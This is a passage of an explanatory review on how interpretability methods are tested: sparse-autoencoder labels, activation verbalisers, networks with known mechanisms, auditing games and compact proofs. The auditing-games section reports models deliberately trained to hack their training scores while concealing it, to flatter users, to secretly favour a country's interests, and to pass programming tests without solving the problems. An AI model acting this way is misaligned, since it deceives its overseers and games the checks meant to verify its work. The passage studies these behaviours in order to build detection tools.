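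The choice of passages has improved too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes a label receives weakly activating passages as well as the strongest ones. The test passages come from different articles and also cover the full range of activation. In the harder test, half of the passages don't activate the feature but do activate a similar one. Two language models from different developers write labels and grade each other's. A label that fits only the strongest passages, or only one model's way of describing things, is less likely to pass.

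Some common scores would miss crude mistakes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether a score falls when researchers wrongly shorten or lengthen the list of inputs that a label covers. Scores based on top-activating and random passages failed this test, as did scores based only on highly activating inputs.

Newer test sets can also reveal the answers. Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Most of the activating passages had been cut so that the strongest token was in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels and 0.5 for guessing. Chen rebuilt the marks from Neuronpedia's code because the site hadn't stored them. If the marks on inactive passages were in random positions, the rule would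 score 0.880.

In the few cases where the rule was wrong, the language models rarely made the same mistake, so they may not have relied on the position. Chen's remedy is to repeat the test with labels shuffled among features. On passages cut at random points, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score did depend on the labels.

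A label can also predict well when one feature activates without distinguishing that feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that experts used only 235 different labels for 722 features and gave 101 of them the label "plural nouns". The label may be true of all 101, but the experts' notes show that some of these features respond mainly in algebra or in scientific writing. McCann proposes pairing a text that activates only the labeled feature with one that activates only a similar feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge, using the label, picks the right text. A label equally true of both features would score about 0.5.

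Another check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature activates. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which no newly written passage activated. Three of them may have stayed inactive because the relevant words came at the very start of the passage.

### Judging a feature without a label

A poor score may reflect a bad label, a bad judge or a feature with no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025) leave out the label in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The judge receives five short passages, four that activate the feature and one that activates only other features, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

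Paulo and Belrose, both at EleutherAI, took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and answered correctly 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to score high or low on the same features as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between its scores and theirs.

The test shows that a feature's passages have something recognisable in common, but not what that is or whether the network uses it. BERT's neuron 221 would probably have passed the test on each dataset separately. The four activating passages also come from the same tenth of the feature's range, so the test can miss differences between strong and weak responses. When Paulo and Belrose mixed passages from different parts of the range, a language model could often pick out a weakly activating passage among strongly activating ones. This suggests that many features don't have a uniform meaning.

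### Rewarding text that reconstructs an activation

A verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's activation and describes it in words. No one can write the correct description of an activation for it to learn from, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it with a second model, the reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. If *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, then

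reward = −(squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*)

Both models begin as copies of the model under study and first practise on summaries that another language model wrote.

The reward depends only on whether a description helps the reconstructor, so a false description can raise it. In one case, the verbaliser wrongly claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular set of royal annals. Suppose that "a text about history" gives a squared distance of 0.6, and that naming the annals reduces it to 0.4. The reward would rise from −0.6 to −0.4 because the false detail suggests the right country and period.

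The Anthropic team found evidence that false details can help in this way. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed the reconstructions most, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed them more than deleting unrelated false ones. The team also tested whether the two models shared a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

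Some true and informative statements earn no reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so any guess of length 1 still has an average squared distance of 2 from the activation, the same as without the description.

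### Three judges of the same description

Lek and colleagues' study, from September 2026, uses a language model as judge in three separate roles:

| Judge | Material it receives | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The description and a question | Whether the description contains the answer |
| Source support | The description and the source text | Which claims the text supports, contradicts or leaves unsupported |
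| Writing | The description only | Unclear wording, contradictions and repetition |

They applied it to four verbalisers that Anthropic had released. The utility judge used the descriptions to classify properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy, and to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. But the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims that the second judge assessed. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a verbaliser that the researchers had trained themselves invented several other names.

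These findings are compatible, since a description with the wrong name can still show that the text is about a singer's real name. An unsupported claim can also describe the activation correctly, because the model may have made an inference that the text doesn't justify. The second judge did not assess claims about the model's hidden computations, so the percentages don't measure how often those claims are wrong.

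When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. These trends could occur together without one causing the other, but changing the reward also changed the rate of unsupported claims. The new reward measures how much a description helps to recover an activation from noisy versions of it, which gives credit for statements like "horizontal". For Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were unsupported or contradicted with the new reward and 78% with the old one, while classification accuracy was about 84% with both.

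### Answering from the text alone

Most of the utility questions are about the source text, which the researcher already has. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether verbalisers add anything to that text. They define privileged information as information that is accessible from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

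They tested two methods on six sets of questions, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in a text. LIT trains a verbaliser to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training. As a control, the researchers gave a model of the same type the text and the question but no activations:

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
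|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verbalisers must have read something from the activations, because they didn't receive the text. But they could have recovered the name of the country and supplied the currency from their own knowledge. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from its reconstruction. When the model received a whole layer's activations, this method matched LIT on most of the tasks.

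Li and colleagues trained the model under study on facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food, to separate the two models' knowledge. When the people and their attributes were all fictional, both methods scored 0. When the attributes were real but shuffled among people, the verbalisers guessed the stereotypical answers from before the shuffle more accurately than the answers the model had learned.

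The researchers also taught the fictional facts to the verbaliser. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT was right 24% of the time when the model under study had also learned such facts and 27% when it hadn't, so there is no sign that LIT's answers drew on the model's knowledge. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. These results cover two methods on 8-billion-parameter models and don't show that newer verbalisers fail in the same way.

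### Separating a reading from a guess

The most basic comparison is with a text-only baseline, and only accuracy above it is evidence of privileged information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness. Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the verbaliser and the model under study would answer differently. If the verbaliser gives the studied model's answer, it can't have relied on its own knowledge.

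Another way to rule out the text as the source of an answer is to ask about something that isn't in it. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used models trained to hold a secret word that never appeared in their outputs. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, had to identify the word. When the researchers could list the possible words, having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy and the best indication of which answers to trust.

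Near-miss examples rule out guesses from the general topic. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that require opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The utility judge answered a question about one text using first its own description and then the description of the other. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the separation is

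ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

A description that mentions only the loan of a book would score 0. During training, the average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, depending on the model, so the descriptions came to contain details specific to each text. A verbaliser that only copied the text would also pass this test, so the test needs to be used alongside the text-only baseline.

The utility judge also can't be shown the source text, since it could then answer from that and ignore the description. It could still answer from general knowledge, so Lek and colleagues also asked it the questions without any description, and it did no better than chance on the paired texts.

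None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the information. That requires a causal test. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's description at the line break suggested the rhyme "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to suggest "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

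The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did, although neither word refers to odd numbers. The effect depended on the exact set-up and did not appear on Anthropic's public service.

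These interventions support the words that the researchers changed. They provide little evidence about the rest of the description, because any false claims left in both versions would largely cancel out when the researchers took the difference.

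## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Researchers who test circuits, features and verbalisers usually do not know the correct answer. Some therefore build a network, or a set of activations, whose workings they know in advance. They can then run a method on many such cases and estimate *f* directly by counting how often the method accepts a false explanation.

Testing a method on a model whose mechanism is known avoids circularity only if the known answer doesn't depend on the test. Suppose a researcher set the weights of head H by hand so that it carries the country. A method that outputs "H carries the capital" is wrong, however well that explanation scores. But if she knows what H does only because patching it gave the results she expected, a method based on patching will probably give the same answer as hers even if that answer is wrong.

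### Programs compiled into transformers

The most reliable answers come from networks that are constructed instead of trained. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position in a text separately, as an MLP layer does. The other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

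One of these programs computes the share of characters so far that are "x", which is the example Miller and colleagues used to compare ablations. On the string "xacx", the compiled network works like this:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: is this character "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head: average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler builds each step from a library of hand-made parts, arranges the steps in layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. In this network, 12 of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold the rows of the table.

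Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables never share dimensions, so they are an easy test for a method that looks for one direction per variable. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compressed version with a smaller residual stream. Training penalised wrong outputs and any difference from the original network's activations at each layer. The "x" program needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. The compressed version of a program that sorts numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed one seemed to store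 the position as a size along a single dimension. The original program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked, and checking only the outputs wouldn't have revealed this.

### Networks trained to implement a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train more natural networks while controlling which components do the work. They start from an algorithm, usually a compiled network, and assign each of its components to a component of a new network. Training then combines three goals:

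1. The new network should perform the task.
2. When the researchers patch a component of the algorithm and the matching component of the network, using the same two inputs, the outputs should agree.
3. When they patch a component with no assigned role, the output should stay correct.

Earlier researchers had used the first two goals. Gupta and colleagues added the third because components outside the intended circuit could otherwise help produce the answer. Patching those components often changed the answer in networks trained without the third goal, but had little effect in networks trained with it. Their collection has 86 small networks, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In the one layer they plot, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary network than those of a compiled one.

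Gupta and colleagues trained the main networks until both kinds of patch gave the right result every time on held-out inputs, which is an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Because they trained until the networks reached that score, it can't count as a discovery about the network. It is still more informative than the same score after a search for an alignment map, because they fixed the assignment before training and matched whole components, so a flexible map could not be doing the computation.

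But the known circuits are only as reliable as the patches used to establish them. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, some outside it mattered too. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, though many researchers consider ablation with zeros unreliable. A possible reason is that the training objectives penalise a component outside the circuit if its effect varies between inputs, but not if it contributes the same amount every time. A patch from another input leaves that constant contribution in place, while zeros remove it.

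Tests that resemble the training therefore have an advantage. This may explain part of the gap Geng and colleagues found between zeros and activations from other prompts, since they measured it on networks from this collection.

The training may also put some search methods at a disadvantage. ACDC, which doesn't use gradients, clearly beat a method that uses them to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear winner. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. But a method that averages gradients over several points between the two inputs did about as well as ACDC, so the disadvantage doesn't affect every method that uses gradients.

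### Activations built from known features

The *InterpBench* networks each perform one task and have too few features to test an SAE properly. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations instead of using a network. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

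In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common were active in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million, because feature frequency also varies widely in real SAEs.

| | Explained variance of the other three designs | Features recovered by TopK | Features recovered by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | about 0.67 | 99.9% | almost none |
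| Uneven frequencies | about 0.71 | 43% | 7–9% |

When features occur with uneven frequencies, an SAE can explain much of the variance with few correct features, because the most common 10% of features account for about 63% of all feature activity. An SAE that learns only those can already reconstruct a good deal of its input. This can't explain the result with equal frequencies, where one design reached an explained variance of 0.67 although only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with anything in its dictionary. That design must have reconstructed its input using directions that were nearly all wrong.

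TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency task could be solved. TopK keeps the same number of features for every activation, while another design fixes only the total over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule restricts the alternative solutions that training can find. The data didn't quite follow this rule, since the number of active features varied around 20. Some of the failures with uneven frequencies may count less against the designs, because any method would struggle to learn a feature that almost never appears.

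These activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, the same structure that SAEs assume in real networks. If a design recovers every feature, that shows the design works when the assumption holds, but it is no evidence that the assumption holds in a language model. The failures are more informative, because three designs missed most of the features even though the assumption was true by construction.

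### Published circuits as answer keys

Researchers who want to test a method on a real language model often use a circuit that other people have published. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran six search methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They compared each method's 15 top-ranked components with a list of 15 heads from the published circuit:

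| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads in its top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

The first three methods estimate the effect of patching from gradients. Each has a perfect patching score but ranks only 9 or 10 of the 15 published heads among its top components. These results don't show whether the methods missed important heads, the published list includes heads that matter less than first thought, or more than one circuit can do the task, as in the network with two separate routes to the answer.

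The two columns measure different sets of components. The patching score covers the whole circuit, and Seth and colleagues report that circuits for other models at the same setting keep about 70% of the components. A published head that a method ranks 16th counts as missed in the last column but may still contribute to the perfect score in the first.

CD-T's 0% also reflects the list as much as the method, because 12 of CD-T's top 15 components are MLP layers, which the published explanation doesn't cover.

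In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small, rewarding it for small circuits that stayed faithful. On six behaviours that the agent hadn't trained on, its circuits contained 42 of 44 published components. Khadka argues that the published circuits are independent evidence, because people found them without using the agent's reward, and concludes that the agent captured the real mechanisms.

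The researchers and the agent worked separately but relied on similar evidence. The researchers found the indirect-object circuit by patching, and the agent's reward also comes from patching, so a component that looks important only because of how patching works could appear in both results. The circuits were also large, with 480 to 1,175 connections, and GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers for them to connect. To interpret the 42 out of 44, we would need to know how many published components a random circuit of the same size contains.

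### Language models trained to follow a hidden rule

Researchers can train a full language model to follow a known rule, then check explanations of the model against that rule without relying on patching. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input lists ten facts, and the hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A rule might be "if the car is red, buy it only if it was made after 2015; otherwise, buy it only if it was made before then".

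An agent made of language models sees ten inputs with the decisions of the model under test and writes a rule for them. It then uses the rule to predict that model's decisions on 90 other inputs. Some agents also receive the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten inputs. The predictions are checked against the model's actual decisions, so plausible text or a good reconstruction does not by itself improve a tool's result.

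Zhong and colleagues wanted to rule out what they call the elicitation confounder. If a model will reveal its rule when asked, an investigator who uses internal tools may succeed for that reason, and the tools will get the credit. They therefore trained a third of the models to give true explanations of their decisions, a third to give false ones, and a third to give none. These are the average percentages of correct predictions:

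| What the agent received besides the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model answered truthfully, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, worked best. It and a simpler gradient method were generally 3 to 5 points better than the examples alone. The SAE and circuit-tracing methods did not reliably help.

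An agent might fail to make use of a good tool, so Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' scores directly. In the car task, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in the SAE methods' scores. The SAE scores also did no better than chance at identifying the facts in the rule, so the agent wasn't the only problem.

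This answer key records which facts determine the output, but not which components compute it. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store their rules as trees. Gradient methods measure how the output depends on the input, which is very close to what the key records, while a circuit tracer could identify the components correctly and still give the agent little help. *Pando* is therefore a better test of whether a tool helps to predict behaviour than of whether a mechanistic explanation is true.

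### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators search a model for a hidden behaviour that someone else has planted. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. The teams didn't know the answer, so this test is much easier to fail than one that asks people whether a label looks convincing. But their success doesn't show that interpretability tools were responsible, because some techniques in the 2025 study, such as having the model write the user's next message, need no access to its internals.

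Human teams also can't repeat the challenge once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and one agent uncovered the hidden goal in the same challenge. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger set of 56 models with 14 behaviours between them, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. One of the ten could be right by luck, but the number of guesses is the same for every tool tested.

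The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which does not use the target model's internals. With this tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text outside the chat format.

How the researchers planted the behaviours helps to explain this result. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from example conversations. Having the model continue plain text worked far better on the models trained on documents, which are also plain text. A benchmark with only those models would have exaggerated the tool's value.

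The effect of interpretability tools depended even more on how the models were trained. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models that received the stronger kind. They could still make a large difference in single cases. With SAE features, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them, although having the model continue plain text succeeded in 15 of 16.

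A tool can have a low success rate even when its output is correct. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Internal tools can do better against black-box methods when the answer doesn't depend on an agent's investigation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that activation oracles matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks in which a model keeps a secret.

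### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Researchers who build these tests usually argue that failing one is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Gupta and colleagues say that a method that can't find the circuit in their small networks won't find faithful ones in large models, and Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about planted rules. This argument is reasonable when the planted mechanism suits the method's assumptions, as the artificial activations suited SAEs, but weaker when the way the model was built makes the method harder to apply. For example, the very small gradients in the *InterpBench* networks could cause a method to fail even if it works well on ordinary networks.

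Success on planted behaviours may not transfer to other behaviours, because planted ones can be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

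An agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, a verbaliser or an SAE, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. For both models studied, agents with any of the three tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a model narrowly to have a quirk leaves unusual content in its activations. To find a model's secret word, for example, an investigator can look for an active concept that is not in the prompt. But the cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt. Tool outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For changes that altered the behaviour, the verbaliser's output gave the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

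The comparison with auditing games is imperfect because the task and the origin of the behaviour both changed. In the games, investigators have to name a hidden behaviour, while here the agent already knew the behaviour and had to predict what would change it. The researchers also barred tools that alter activations, since using them could come close to running the experiment itself. Setting the same task for planted and natural behaviours would show how much of the difference comes from the planting.

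## Predictions, proofs and practical use as outside checks

Karvonen and colleagues checked predictions against the model's behaviour, so the interpretability tools had no influence on the correct answer. Researchers can hold explanations of ordinary networks to similar outside standards by using them to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, to prove something about the network's accuracy, or to do a practical job that people also have other ways of doing.

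### A prediction that could fail

In the invented example from the first section, head H carries the country and layer L turns it into the capital. Suppose the researcher studies L's weights and finds that for 20 of 200 countries they favour the wrong city, such as Sydney for Australia. She writes down the 20 countries before asking the model about any of them. The model then gets the capital wrong for 20 countries, and 15 of them are on her list. A random list of 20 would have contained about two of the countries the model got wrong.

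A random list is a weak baseline, even though 15 is far more than the two errors it would contain. Someone who has never looked inside the model could list countries whose capital is not their best-known city. If that list contains 12 of the 20 errors, studying L has helped her predict only three more. The cases where the two lists disagree are the most informative, such as a country whose capital is its best-known city but for which L's weights nevertheless produce the wrong answer.

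She also has to make the list in advance, because an explanation built to fit a known result can't fail to predict it. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that researchers mostly interpret phenomena after someone has discovered them. Its example is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

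Researchers often interpret an attention head by reducing its queries and keys to a few directions and studying those. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) put such simplified versions back into the network and compared its outputs with those of the original.

One study trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of ten. The models had to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back, which they did by attending to the most recent bracket that was still open. A simplified version that kept only four directions in the second layer's queries and keys gave nearly the same answers as the original model on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect.

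The four directions came from a sample of the training data, so they were likely to do well in a test on similar data. They seem to have captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the model needed for new patterns. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the problem in another small network. When the researchers kept only its two strongest directions, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly but identified a hard one only at chance level. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard one. How strongly a network represents a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much the feature matters.

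Another simplification put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original on both familiar and new patterns and failed to match it only on strings nested more deeply than any in training, so passing on one kind of unfamiliar data doesn't guarantee passing on another. On the deeper strings, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better, so a researcher relying on the simplified model would have missed some of the original's failures.

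Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The mismatch was worst on words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying a single head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap.

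### Predicting a model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used mechanisms found on familiar data to predict when a model would fail on new data. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two others. Earlier researchers had proposed an algorithm that compares the price with each limit. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate its variables on familiar prompts, then made the prompts unfamiliar, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method works as follows:

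1. Run the model on a new question and record its answer, along with the activation along the directions that DAS found.
2. Patch that part of the activation into runs on familiar questions.
3. Measure how strongly those runs now favour the answer the model gave to the new question.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question about lira. If the patch produces "yes" in nine of ten familiar runs, the model probably computed the usual variable, so the method predicts a correct answer. If the patch produces "yes" in only four, the model may have reached its answer some other way, so the method predicts a mistake.

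Huang and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. On unfamiliar data, their method improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included the model's own confidence and probes trained without regard to the mechanism.

This is better evidence than a high interchange intervention accuracy, because DAS did not train on whether the new answers were correct. It doesn't fully establish the mechanism, since unfamiliar prompts may disrupt many parts of a network at once, so a direction with another role could also become less reliable. Repeating the procedure with directions that DAS found for a false algorithm would test this.

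In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's individual mistakes. GPT-2 small picks the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 100 of the indirect-object sentences. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described, run with average activations in the rest of the model, agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because mistakes are rare, it still agreed on almost 99% of all sentences. Automatically discovered circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the mistakes, even though they had been selected to match the model's full output.

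When a model makes a mistake, it has often only narrowly favored the wrong answer, so a small disturbance can change its choice. On one set of science questions, a circuit for a Llama model agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Agreement was 46.7% for correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins, so the circuit was not specifically worse at reproducing errors. On the indirect-object task, agreement was still lower for errors after the same adjustment.

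Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and restored 63 combinations of head and word position. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, this raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one example, the restored heads changed what the name movers attended to, so the circuit answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the model did.

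The search rewarded the circuit for reproducing errors, so a rise was expected on the sentences used in the search. The fresh sentences are a harder test, but the task allows only two answers, and anything that favours the repeated name will reproduce some errors. The researchers therefore compared their circuit with random additions of the same size and with a simple bias towards the repeated name, and it did better than both. The comparison with a bias was useful because, in a separate attempt to repair an automatically discovered circuit, a simple bias had reproduced at least as many errors as the repair.

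### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation can also help to prove that a network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, the network's one attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

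Running such a network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) proves its exact accuracy, but this becomes impossible for larger networks and longer inputs. A compact proof uses the explanation to check fewer cases, and guarantees only a lower bound on the accuracy.

One of the proofs shows that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. For example, the proof covers (12, 40, 25, 7) by checking inputs such as (12, 40, 12, 7) and (25, 40, 25, 7). Shorter proofs also simplify the network's computations and use worst-case values for whatever the simplification leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces each unexplained part with the most harmful value possible.

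| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. This trade-off between proof length and guarantee reflects the explanation's quality. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention more closely matched the pattern in the explanation.

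In a compact proof, a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof has to hold for the actual weights. At worst, the guarantee is useless, such as "the accuracy is at least 0%". A search for an alignment map lacks this protection, because a flexible enough map can make a false explanation score 100%.

However, the guarantee also depends on how skilfully the researchers write the proof. The last two rows use much the same understanding of the network, but better handling of the worst cases doubles the guarantee. In another pair of proofs, a better bound on the leftover errors raised it from 0.0003% to 63.3%. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a poor proof of a good explanation. The calculation also doesn't use the researcher's labels for the parts, so relabelling a part from "country" to "capital" would leave the proof unchanged.

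### Small errors in the worst case

Such proofs are hard to shorten mainly because unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose the correct answer leads by 7 points, and ten unexplained parts each add 1 point to that lead or subtract 1 from it. If the parts were random and independent, they would overturn the answer about 1% of the time. But a researcher who doesn't know how they combine has to allow for all ten subtracting a point at once, so she can't guarantee that the answer is ever right.

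When Gross and colleagues simplified attention, reducing the whole calculation to a single direction caused only a small error. Simplifying each of the matrices multiplied in the calculation instead made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, a researcher could understand everything that can be described simply in a network and still be unable to prove much about the network. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

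They also applied the method to 604 more networks with inputs of other lengths, but all had a single attention layer and no MLP layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test for causal explanations from any source and cites follow-ups from 2024 and 2025. The 2024 follow-up is about networks with a single hidden layer that learn an operation from abstract algebra. Proofs about language models are much harder, partly because a proof needs a formal definition of a correct answer, which most uses of language don't have.

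### Locating a fact and editing it

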